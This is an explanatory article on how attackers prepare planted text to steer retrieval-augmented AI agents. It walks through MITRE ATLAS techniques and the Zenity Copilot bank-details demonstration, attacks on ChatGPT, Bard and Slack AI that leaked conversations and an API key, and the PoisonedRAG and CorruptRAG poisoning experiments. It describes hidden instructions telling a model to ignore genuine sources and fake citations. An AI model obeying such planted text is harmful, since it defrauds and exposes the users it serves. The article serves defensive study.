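# How attackers prepare retrieval content and prompts to steer AI agents

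## How AI agents retrieve text, and where planted text enters

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can trigger actions such as sending an email, running code or editing a file. An agent fetches text that its user did not write and may never read, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. Someone who controls a piece of that text can try to control the agent through it. Attackers do much of their work beforehand. They write content that the agent's search is likely to bring up and instructions that the model is likely to follow, and they test both where the defender cannot see. How well this preparation works depends on how agents find text and what the model does with it.

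### Models, agents and context windows

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this through training rather than from hand-written rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a neural network, its "weights", whenever the model makes mistakes on a very large body of examples. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so any information specific to a request has to be supplied as text. All the text a model processes before it produces its next output is its context window, which typically holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the system has fetched.

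*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, instead defines an agent by its six parts: the model, a planning module, memory, tools, an interface to other agents, and the software environment that runs them all. Memory and tools matter most here because outside text enters through them.

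Agents work in a loop. The model's output selects a tool, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes into the context window before the model produces its next output. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, identifies this loop as an opening for hijacking because a web page fetched at one step helps determine the next action. Chu notes that tool results typically enter the context without any explicit mark of how far the model should trust them.

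### From a query to an action

Models usually get outside documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a query and places them in the model's context before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Knowledge stored in a model's weights is hard to update or trace to a source, so they joined a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a retriever picked the best passages and the system appended them to the question. Replacing the Wikipedia index updated the system's knowledge without retraining.

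An attacker who can write to the index can change the system's answers without changing the model. This takes much less work than corrupting the model's training data.

A company might give its staff an assistant that can search shared documents and mail, and can send messages. Before anyone uses it, software splits the documents into passages and stores them in an index. An employee then asks the assistant how to claim back a train fare, and asks it to send the form. The system finds the passages closest to the request and puts both in the model's context window. The model reads them together and produces an answer, or a tool call that fills in the form and emails it to the finance office. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) call this sequence the query-retrieval-action pipeline.

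Planted text is any text an attacker places where an agent may retrieve it, such as an email from outside the company or a page on an internal wiki that contractors can edit. The attacker places it before an employee sends the agent a request, and doesn't need an account with the agent or any direct contact with it. The attack then depends on whether the agent retrieves the text.

The lookup usually works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a separate model in such a way that texts close in meaning have similar lists. To compare two of them, most systems use cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

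cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the lists entry by entry and add the products), and |u| is the length of u. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. In top-k retrieval, the system ranks all its passages by their score against the query and passes only the k best to the model. Chang and colleagues used k = 5 in their experiments.

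Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The query is (1, 0), and the store holds two legitimate documents and one planted text about a different topic.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity with the query | Reaches the model if k = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | Yes |
| Document B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | Yes |
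| Off-topic planted text | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.20 | No |

For document A, the dot product is 0.9 and the length is √(0.81 + 0.09), or about 0.949. Dividing the dot product by the length gives 0.95. The planted text ranks third and never reaches the model, so its instructions have no effect, however well written they are.

Two changes would get the planted text retrieved. If the attacker writes about the subject of the query, so that the embedding moves to, say, (0.8, 0.4), the text's score rises to 0.89 and it displaces document B. If document B is instead removed from the store, the off-topic text comes second without any rewriting, despite its score of 0.20, because top-k retrieval on its own sets no minimum score. Planted text is therefore more easily retrieved from an index with few documents than from one with many, and a laboratory test with only a handful of documents can overstate how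 easily it is retrieved.

Some systems score passages differently. Lewis and colleagues ranked them by the dot product alone, without dividing by the vectors' lengths. This doesn't change the order in the example. Agents also read a good deal of text that reaches them without any embedding. A browsing assistant reads the page its user has open, and a mail assistant may read the newest message. In those cases, "retrieved" means only that the text entered the context window.

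### One channel for instructions and data

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched passages form a single sequence of tokens in the context window. Developers divide this sequence with role tags, which mark one stretch as the user's and another as a tool's output. The tags are supposed to indicate how much authority the text has, so the model may follow instructions in user text but should treat tool output only as information.

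No mechanism outside the model enforces this. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It likens the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection by giving the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so that no input can run as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token from the tokens so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can trick it into misusing. If he is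 right, the tools a designer connects to the model matter at least as much as any filter on what it reads.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated why models do not reliably follow role tags. The study wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When the style of a text suggested one role and its tag stated another, the classifiers showed that the internal activity mostly followed the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is strong evidence that such models infer the source of a text largely from its style, though the method needs access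 to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

The shared channel results from how developers build today's models, and it may not be permanent. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation and gave a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. *ASIDE* (2025) then proposed a design change. An ordinary model converts a token into the same internal numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or a document. The proposed design rotates the numbers for document tokens, so the two differ from the first layer on. Models built this way scored better on separation. Training also helps, and according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), success rates for prompt injection have declined over time. Training makes a model less likely to obey a command in a retrieved document, but nothing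 in the model's construction makes obedience impossible.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first described what is now called direct prompt injection, in which a chatbot's user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are inside content that the system retrieves, and the model treats them as commands although their source has no authority to give any. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker needs. A direct attacker must be able to query the model, while an indirect attacker must control some resource that the model will take in. A direct attack targets the system's operator, but an indirect one can reach any user whose request retrieves the text. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs. A candidate who never touches the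 recruiter's software hides a sentence in the CV that instructs the model to approve it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They wrote it within months of ChatGPT's release, when companies were hurrying to connect models to search engines and mailboxes, and most work on the subject still assumed that attackers typed their prompts directly into the model. They argued that retrieval lets attackers reach a model without doing so. An attacker could put text on a public page and promote it through search-engine optimisation, email it to a mail assistant, or trick a user into pasting it in. They sorted the possible harms, from data theft and fraud to self-spreading messages and denial of service, much as security specialists sort ordinary cyberattacks.

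They also built working demonstrations against Microsoft's Bing Chat (which ran on GPT-4), code-completion tools, and their own test applications. A page open in the browser could steer Bing Chat through text the human visitor did not see. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on products people were using, but did not establish how often it would work against a target that had not been set up for the purpose.

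### Orders and falsehoods

Planted text need not contain an instruction. In the train fare example, someone could add a passage to the company wiki that gives a wrong address for the finance office. If the assistant then sends the claim form there, with the employee's bank details on it, it has done exactly what its user asked, using wrong information. Perfect separation of instructions from data would not have prevented this, because the model used the passage as data. A filter that looks for commands would not have caught the passage either.

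How much a false passage can mislead a model depends partly on what the model already knows. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one standard question set, compared with about 44% over the whole set, so it relied heavily on what it retrieved. However, a confident wrong answer does more harm than a missing right one, and models have grown a great deal since 2020. A model has no knowledge of its own about a particular company's fare rules with which to check a retrieved page.

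Planted instructions can steer an agent without making false claims. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product. The seller's text left all product facts unchanged but added general directions that led a shopper's assistant to favour the product and to argue for it using what the assistant knew about the shopper. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of cases in which the user chose the seller's product rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral text. All the users were simulated by language models, including GPT-5, so the figures can't be used to predict how people would choose. They do show that checking a page for accuracy can entirely miss the problem, which is that a seller with permission to publish a product description has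 no authority to direct someone else's agent.

The literature does not consistently distinguish planted instructions from planted false information. Chang and colleagues list misinformation as a possible goal of injected text, alongside phishing and running commands. Chu lists poisoning a RAG store separately from injection through tool results and pairs them with different defences, mainly write-access controls and provenance records for the store, and filtering, isolation and limited privileges for the tools. However, Chu's division is based on where the text enters, and a poisoned store can contain instructions as easily as false information.

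### The chain an attack has to complete

For a planted text to succeed on a given query, the system must have indexed it, the search must retrieve it, and the model must act on it. The ordinary rule for conditional probabilities turns this into a product:

chance of success = P(indexed) × P(retrieved, if indexed) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Planted text is "acted on" when the model follows an instruction in it or relies on a falsehood in it. A page on the open web is "indexed" when it is among the pages the agent's search tool can search. Three techniques in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, target different steps in the chain. RAG poisoning targets indexing, retrieval content crafting targets retrieval, and prompt crafting targets the model's response.

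In a made-up example, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a text into the index. Once indexed, the text matches the query well and is retrieved 90% of the time, and the model acts on it in 8% of the cases where it appears. The attack's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.036, or 3.6%. Testing retrieval alone would give 90%, and testing with the text already in the context window would give 8%. Both figures would be correct for what they measure, but they would overstate the risk to the company because each leaves out the other steps.

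The 3.6% applies to one query, but a text that gets into the index usually stays there. If twenty employees ask the same question and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.928²⁰), about 39%, where 0.928 is the chance that an indexed text fails on a single query. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since a model that ignores a passage once will tend to ignore it again. Even so, a small risk per query can add up when people ask the same question every day.

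Most studies measure only one of the three factors. Chang and colleagues, who aimed to measure retrieval under natural queries (questions an ordinary user would ask), criticize earlier evaluations for mostly assuming that the malicious text would be retrieved. In some, the malicious text was in the latest email and the user asked about that email. Others used a store with a single malicious text in it, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words. The attack success rate from such a test, which is the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker wanted, estimates P(acted on, if retrieved).

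Multiplying the retrieval rate from one study by the rate at which models follow planted instructions in another is not a safe way to estimate how often an attack succeeds. The same text has to score well with an embedding model and then steer a language model, and wording that helps with one may hurt with the other.

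## The ATLAS techniques, followed through a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot

In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity manipulated Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, with a single email. When a user asked Copilot for a company's bank details to pay it, Copilot gave the attacker's account details instead. The demonstration shows a commercial product indexing a malicious email, retrieving it and acting on it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides the attack into 14 steps, six of which come before Zenity sent the email.

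### How ATLAS divides an attack

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Much of it parallels ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. A tactic is an attacker's purpose, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection, and a technique is a method that serves it. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release, 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which covers getting to use a model, and AI attack staging, which covers preparing an attack tailored to it.

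A case study is a sequence of steps, and for each one MITRE names a technique and a tactic and briefly describes what the attacker did. One technique can serve different tactics. For example, making an agent use its tools counts as privilege escalation (gaining permissions the attacker did not have) in the Copilot case, but as execution in a case about an email worm. MITRE also labels each case as an exercise or an incident. The Copilot case is an exercise because researchers carried out the attack to show that it was possible.

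The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 organisations, including Microsoft, has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 cases since 2024. It also announces monthly releases. An older case may therefore lack a technique because MITRE had not yet defined it.

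Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity rating, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The ratings don't measure how often a technique works or how much damage it does.

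The table gives the techniques in the Copilot case that concern planted text, in the order in which they first appear there.

| Technique | Tactic in this case | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-indexed targets (AML.T0064) | Reconnaissance | Finds out which data sources a RAG system indexes | Demonstrated |
| Discover LLM system information (AML.T0069) | Discovery | Learns how the system instructs its model, including the marks that divide its prompt and the names of its functions | Demonstrated |
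| Retrieval content crafting (AML.T0066) | Resource development | Writes content that users' queries will retrieve, so as to influence a user | Demonstrated |
| Prompt crafting (AML.T0065) | Resource development | Uses knowledge of the target to write prompts that get past its defences, and may refine them until they work consistently | Realized |
| Prompt infiltration via public-facing application (AML.T0093) | Initial access | Sends malicious prompts in through email, shared documents or a service desk, for an AI system to take in later | Demonstrated |
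| Prompt obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Defense evasion | Hides instructions or retrieval content from people or from automatic detectors | Demonstrated |
| RAG poisoning (AML.T0070) | Persistence | Gets malicious content into the data a RAG system indexes | Demonstrated |
| False RAG entry injection (AML.T0071) | Defense evasion | Makes part of a retrieved text look to the model like a separate document | Demonstrated |

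MITRE allows for retrieval content that accompanies a prompt injection and for content that stands alone in its own document or email. A page with a false address for the finance office would therefore qualify, even with no instruction to the model. The boundary with RAG poisoning is less clear, because MITRE's definition of RAG poisoning includes content targeted so that it "would always surface" for a particular query, which is also the aim of retrieval content crafting. Analysts can distinguish the two by using "retrieval content crafting" for writing the text and "RAG poisoning" for getting it into the index.

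### Six steps before the email

Zenity established that Copilot indexes every email that arrives in an inbox, even if the recipient never opens it. The indexing step is therefore almost certain to succeed once an attacker's message reaches the inbox, and staff who have learned not to open suspicious mail are no safer. According to MITRE, attackers can find out what a system indexes by reading its public documentation or by using it.

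The researchers also used Copilot to develop the attack and to carry it out. MITRE counts this as a separate step, under AI model access. It is easy to overlook because it involves no intrusion. Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses, so an attacker can study the product without any contact with the eventual victim.

The researchers questioned Copilot and worked out from its answers how the system arranges the text it gives the model. They identified the marks that separate parts of the prompt and the labels Copilot puts on excerpts and references. They also learned the names of the function that searches a company's data and the object that holds an email. MITRE lists finding the marks and finding the names as two steps, both under the Discovery tactic.

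This information is useful to an attacker because the model can treat an email that uses the system's own labels as something the system produced. A designer might see little harm in a model revealing it, since none of it is secret in the way a password is.

For the retrieval content crafting, Zenity used this knowledge to write a passage about a company's bank details, aimed at a user who needs them for a wire transfer, and put the attacker's account in it. MITRE records only that Zenity wrote the content for specific user queries, and doesn't say how often the search returned the email or how many other messages it had to outrank.

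Prompt crafting came sixth. Zenity needed instructions that would override the ones Microsoft had given Copilot, and it found them by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot, so only the finished prompt reached the victim's organisation. MITRE does not report how many drafts Zenity tried.

An attacker who tests on a separate instance of Copilot learns more about whether the model will follow an instruction than about whether the victim's search will find the text. Two copies of Copilot may respond to an instruction in much the same way, but they search different mailboxes, and the victim's may hold many more messages about bank details than the test one.

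### From one email to a false account

Zenity then sent the email to a user at the target organisation. MITRE's title for the case includes the words "as an insider", but MITRE classifies this step as prompt infiltration via a public-facing application, a technique open to outsiders. It does not state whether Zenity used a company account or an outside address. This matters to defenders because an attack that works from an outside address is open to anyone who can send email, not just employees and people who have stolen an employee's login.

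The researchers hid the malicious part of the email from its recipient. MITRE lists this step after the sending, but the researchers must have done it before they sent the email, so the preparation was a little longer than six steps.

Zenity had nothing more to do once Copilot had indexed the email. MITRE classifies the RAG poisoning as persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system, because the instructions take effect whenever a search retrieves the email. An ordinary phishing message can usually work only once, when the recipient reads it, whereas this email could stay in the index until someone asked about bank details.

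When a user asks that question and the search returns the email, four of MITRE's steps take place in a single response:

- Part of the email carries the label that Copilot uses for excerpts, so the model treats it as an excerpt from a real document. This is the false RAG entry injection.
- Instructions in the email take effect as an indirect prompt injection.
- Those instructions direct the model to use this email as its only source and to disregard the rest of the search results.
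- They also control how the model cites the email, so that the answer appears with a reference, as a properly sourced answer would.

The false entry may work through the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, though they did not test Copilot.

MITRE classifies the instruction to disregard other results as privilege escalation and describes the search plugin as compromised. This is a loose use of "privilege escalation", because the search had to run normally for the email to reach the context window, and MITRE describes no change to anyone's permissions. The attacker gained control over which search results the model used.

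The citation is meant to influence the user rather than the model. People who don't fully trust an assistant often look for a source, and here the answer has one. According to MITRE, the reference makes the user more likely to go ahead with the transfer. This seems reasonable, but it wasn't tested with real users in this case. A careful employee who opened the reference would find an unexpected email instead of a supplier record. Many companies also confirm new bank details by telephone, which would stop the payment even if Copilot's answer was convincing.

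The fourteenth step, financial loss, did not happen. MITRE says the organisation or individual would lose money if the victim made the transfer. The exercise showed that Copilot could be made to present false bank details as a sourced answer, but it did not show that a victim would act on them.

The email contained false bank details, which the attacker wanted the user to read, and instructions that kept genuine documents out of the answer, where they might have contradicted those details. MITRE reports no test of the false details without the instructions, so we can't tell from this case how much the instructions added. If the mailbox held no genuine record of the company's account, the false details alone might have been enough.

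In a reply that MITRE quotes from the news site The Register, Microsoft said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems to identify and reduce such threats. Microsoft did not dispute the demonstration or announce a specific fix in that reply. MITRE's entry does not record whether the same email would work today. The model and the filtering around it may have changed a great deal since August 2024, so the case is weak evidence about the current product.

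### Demonstrations against ChatGPT, Bard and Slack

Two earlier cases, both from the security research blog Embrace the Red, needed much less preparation. In both, the aim was to extract information rather than insert false information.

In the May 2023 case, the researcher put a prompt for ChatGPT on a public web page. When a user's question led ChatGPT to fetch the page through a plugin called WebPilot, the prompt made the model include an image in its answer whose web address contained the user's conversation. ChatGPT displayed the image automatically, which sent the conversation to a server that the attacker would control. The researcher also showed that the page could make WebPilot call a second plugin, for the travel company Expedia, without the user asking for it.

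The November 2023 case used the same idea against Google's Bard, which could read the target's documents. The researcher put the prompt in a Google Doc and shared it with the target. When Bard retrieved the document to answer a question, it produced an image that sent the conversation to the researcher. The browser restricted where images could load from, but this did not prevent the leak. MITRE notes that Google has since fixed the vulnerability.

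An attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, resembles the Copilot attack more closely. A researcher with a non-administrator account in a Slack workspace wrote a message to match a question about an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service, and posted the message in a public channel, which Slack AI indexes. When the victim asked for the key, the assistant retrieved both the planted message and the real key, which was in one of the victim's private channels. The planted instructions made the assistant answer with a link that contained the key and was presented as a request to log in again. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server.

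The researcher could not read the victim's private channels, but Slack AI could read them on the victim's behalf. A message from someone with few permissions could therefore direct a system with more. This is the confused-deputy problem that David C described.

| Target | Where the attacker plants the text | Steps before planting | What the attacker obtains | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
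| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | 6 of 14 | A false answer, and money if the user pays | Asks for bank details, then makes a transfer |
| ChatGPT with plugins | Web page | 1 of 7 | The conversation | Asks a question that makes ChatGPT fetch the page |
| Google Bard | Shared document | 3 of 7 | The conversation | Asks a question that retrieves the document |
| Slack AI | Message in a public channel | 4 of 8 | An API key | Asks for the key, then clicks a link |

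The step counts partly reflect how finely MITRE divided each case, so they are a poor measure of effort. Two of Bard's three early steps, for example, are for setting up a script to receive the data. The kind of preparation is a more informative difference. MITRE lists prompt crafting in all four cases, but it lists retrieval content crafting, which makes the text match a likely query, only for Copilot and Slack AI and not for ChatGPT or Bard.

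That pattern holds more widely. Of the 35 cases numbered CS0016 to CS0050, 14 include prompt crafting and only two, Copilot and Slack AI, include retrieval content crafting. In most of the other 12, the attacker's text doesn't have to appear in search results. For example, a user asks Google's Gemini to summarise an email, or asks a coding assistant to read a particular web page, and that email or page contains the instructions. In another case, researchers submitted a malicious ticket through a company's public support portal. When a support engineer used Anthropic's Claude to help resolve it, the model posted details of other tickets where the researchers could read them.

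Like the laboratory evaluations that Chang and colleagues criticized, the published demonstrations provide much evidence that agents can obey planted instructions once they read them, but far less about whether an attacker can get an ordinary question to retrieve their text from a large collection. This may be because attackers don't need retrieval content crafting when so many products read new emails and tickets automatically, or because researchers prefer demonstrations that are easy to stage.

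### Where the categories fit badly

ATLAS gives defenders a common vocabulary, and the Copilot case fits it almost perfectly. MITRE created techniques AML.T0064 to AML.T0071 on 12 March 2025 and the Copilot case two days later, and the case uses all eight techniques. MITRE probably drew up at least some of them with this demonstration in mind. If so, the close fit is not independent evidence that attacks in general follow the same sequence. Cases that MITRE did not use to draw up the techniques are a better test, and several of them fit less well.

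The definition of retrieval content crafting describes content that influences "a user of the system" and abuses that user's trust in the system. Both cases that include the technique fit this definition, since each ends with a step a person must take, either making a payment or clicking a link. But if an agent pays invoices itself, planted bank details could lead it to send the money without influencing any user. MITRE lists agentic AI among the platforms the technique applies to, so it evidently means to include agents. Still, a defender who reads only the definition could conclude that the danger lies in misleading answers and that warning users would deal with it.

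The definition also requires the attacker to get the content into the victim's database. That fits a mailbox or a company wiki, but not a public web page that an agent finds through a search engine. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a seller's product description steered a shopper's assistant, though the seller put nothing in a database belonging to the shopper. For web pages, ATLAS has drive-by compromise (AML.T0078), which applies when an agent retrieves a malicious page on a user's behalf. It covers delivery, but not the work of getting the agent to choose that page over its competitors.

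MITRE also classifies similar preparation in different ways. Case CS0020, one of Greshake's demonstrations against Bing Chat, required writing a prompt that would change the model's behaviour, as did the ChatGPT case. MITRE classifies this writing as prompt crafting in the ChatGPT case, but as the broader technique of developing capabilities (AML.T0017) in the Bing Chat case. Age doesn't explain the difference, because the catalogue dates both cases to October 2023, and MITRE last revised both on 22 April 2025, after it had created the prompt crafting technique.

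Morris II (CS0024) is an experimental worm that spreads between email assistants. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, who built it, tested prompts on public model interfaces until they found ones that worked. They then sent an email containing a malicious prompt, which a RAG-based assistant stored in its database. When the assistant later retrieved that email to help write a reply, it copied the prompt into the reply and leaked personal data along with it.

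This preparation closely resembles Zenity's trial and error, but MITRE classifies the testing as direct prompt injection, under execution, and the arrival of the email as tool invocation. It lists neither prompt crafting nor RAG poisoning in the case, even though the title calls Morris II a "RAG-Based Attack". A search of these cases for RAG poisoning would find Copilot and Slack AI but miss Morris II. Counts of how often a technique appears in ATLAS, including the 14 and two given above, therefore depend on MITRE's classification as much as on the attacks themselves.

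MITRE also draws the line between direct and indirect injection differently from case to case. It calls the injection in case CS0048 indirect, although a researcher typed commands straight into the control panel of an exposed agent. In case CS0043, an analysis tool reads instructions inside a piece of malware, and MITRE calls this direct even though the tool's user did not write them. Under NIST's distinction, CS0048 would be direct and CS0043 indirect.

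Prompt crafting is a broad category that includes both Zenity's multi-part prompt, refined over repeated trials, and what MITRE calls a "basic prompt" that stored a list of false facts in ChatGPT's memory. This breadth affects how to read its "Realized" rating. MITRE attributes two of the 14 prompt crafting cases to real attackers and the rest to researchers. One of the two attacker cases is the malware just mentioned, whose author called it Skynet and included a prompt to stop AI tools from reporting it. In the other, someone using the name lkmanka58 inserted a destructive prompt into a release of a coding extension for Amazon's assistant Q.

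Neither attacker needed an AI system to retrieve a text in answer to a query. The Skynet prompt also failed against every model that the security company Check Point tried it on. These two cases support the claim that attackers write malicious prompts for AI systems, which is all the rating requires. They do not show that criminals have refined prompts for planted text the way Zenity did.

Preparation can also continue after delivery begins, although a sequence of numbered steps can make it look like a phase that has ended by then. In case CS0037, researchers suspected that an AI agent was handling a company's support inbox. They wrote a prompt to test this and emailed it to the inbox, and the agent replied to an address they chose. They sent further messages to find out which files and customer records the agent could reach, then wrote another prompt that made the agent collect the customer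 data and email it out. MITRE therefore lists prompt crafting twice, once near the beginning and once after the agent had answered.

A defender can have very different chances of detecting two attacks early, even when both have 14 steps in ATLAS. Zenity refined its prompt on a separate copy of Copilot, so the target had no failed attempts to notice. In the support-inbox case, the researchers learned about the agent by writing to it, and each exchange left messages in the company's systems.

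### What a successful demonstration can establish

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible, meaning that none of the three probabilities in the chain was zero for that text, product and question. The Copilot exercise showed that an email nobody had opened could affect an assistant's answers, which a defender might previously have denied. A demonstration also identifies something to fix, such as the automatic indexing of unopened mail, even if nobody knows how often the attack succeeds.

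The same example is very weak evidence of how often the attack works. Suppose a researcher makes 100 independent attempts and publishes the first that works. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one is virtually certain to work. If each has only a 2% chance, the probability that at least one works is still 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The published account could be identical in both cases, although one attack is 25 times as reliable as the other.

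Real attempts are not independent in this way, since researchers learn from their failures. A prompt refined at length on one system may work nearly every time on that system. MITRE mentions this kind of consistency in its definition of prompt crafting. But for the Copilot case, MITRE reports neither the number of trials nor the share that succeeded, so readers can't tell how reliable the attack is.

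Zenity chose both the planted text and the kind of query it was meant to answer, so it could match the two closely. An attacker has to guess what an employee will type and when. Questions about a supplier's bank details are fairly predictable, which makes them a sensible target for a criminal as well as convenient for a demonstration. Measuring the retrieval rate would require natural queries from people who did not know about the email, and a mailbox full of ordinary correspondence.

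The number of cases in ATLAS also doesn't measure how common these attacks are. Researchers have more reason to publish attacks that work than to write up products that resisted them. Security companies gain attention from successful demonstrations, and they also help shape the catalogue. MITRE says it developed the agent techniques in the September 2025 release with Zenity. Such collaboration makes sense because the people who attack these systems know the most about them, and it doesn't invalidate the Copilot result. But a rise in the number of cases would mainly show that researchers had found more attacks worth reporting. Criminals seldom publish their methods, so a shortage of recorded incidents isn't good evidence of safety either.

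Repeated testing could supply some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripted exercises in which the tester can choose the model. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. A defender could run such an attack many times against their own configuration to measure its success rate for that system and that injected text. The defender would still not know how many attackers are trying, or how well the attackers' preparation would match what the company's employees ask.

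## Experiments on getting planted text retrieved

Published demonstrations such as Zenity's rarely report how often a search returns the planted text. Laboratory experiments can measure this because researchers choose the documents and can repeat the attack on hundreds of questions. Three studies from 2024 to 2026 found that a search through millions of documents will usually return a text written for a particular question. The studies differ in how many texts the attacker must plant and in whether the text makes a false claim or gives an instruction.

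### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false claims in the database of a RAG system. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI, and wants the system to give that answer to anyone who asks the question. The attacker can add texts to the database but cannot read it, and cannot query the language model that will write the answer. In the harder of two settings, the attacker has no access to the retriever either.

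A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the k texts the system retrieves for the question. The generation condition, as Zou and colleagues define it, is that the model gives the wrong answer when it reads that text alone. They define it this way because a text that misleads the model by itself is more likely to mislead it alongside others. A real attacker would first have to get the text into the database, but the experiments skip this step because the researchers put the texts there directly.

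The conditions can conflict because a text that only repeats the question matches it almost perfectly but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from one part that matched the question and another, written by GPT-4, that gave the wrong answer. They also planted each part alone to test whether both were necessary.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of three standard sets. Answers in Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia, and those in MS MARCO come from web pages. The databases held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. For each question, the researchers planted five texts, and the system retrieved five texts from the database. The table gives the attack success rate, with the share of planted texts retrieved in brackets.

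| What the attacker planted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the part that matches the question | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| Only the part that asserts the wrong answer | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Both parts | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

Text that matched the question without answering it achieved almost nothing. The false claim alone did much better, and on HotpotQA the matching text was unnecessary. A claim about a question's subject already resembles the question, so it partly satisfies the retrieval condition.

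The figures in the table are for Google's PaLM 2. Across eight language models, the two-part texts succeeded in 88–99% of cases. With a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, they succeeded in 94–100%. Full access to the retriever's parameters gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

For these rates, an attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response. When the researchers themselves read GPT-4's responses to the Natural Questions set, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. In one response, GPT-4 named the wrong composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", a phrase from the planted text, and then named the right one.

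The number of planted texts matters more. Five texts can fill all five places in the search results, leaving the model with no genuine documents. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, the success rate was 48% on Natural Questions, 54% on HotpotQA and 44% on MS MARCO. With three, it was between 78% and 84%. An attacker who can add only one page to a company wiki should therefore expect a success rate well below the headline figures.

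The planted texts had almost no effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions. The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of its answers changed. A company that checked its assistant with general test questions would probably not notice the attack. The attacker also gains nothing unless someone asks a targeted question.

### One planted text per question

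Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that PoisonedRAG depends on planted texts outnumbering correct ones. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five search results for 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most of the questions, fewer than three results were relevant, so five planted texts would easily outnumber the relevant ones. They then designed CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question.

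CorruptRAG succeeded in 84–98% of cases across the same three question sets and four OpenAI models. Under the same limit, PoisonedRAG's texts succeeded in 52–83% of cases when the attacker had no access to the retriever. The search returned each kind of text at least 95% of the time, so the improvement came almost entirely from the generation condition. CorruptRAG's text asserts the wrong answer and also claims that the correct one is wrong. This second claim gives the model a reason to discount the genuine documents it retrieves. The email in the Copilot demonstration got a similar result by instructing the model to disregard other sources.

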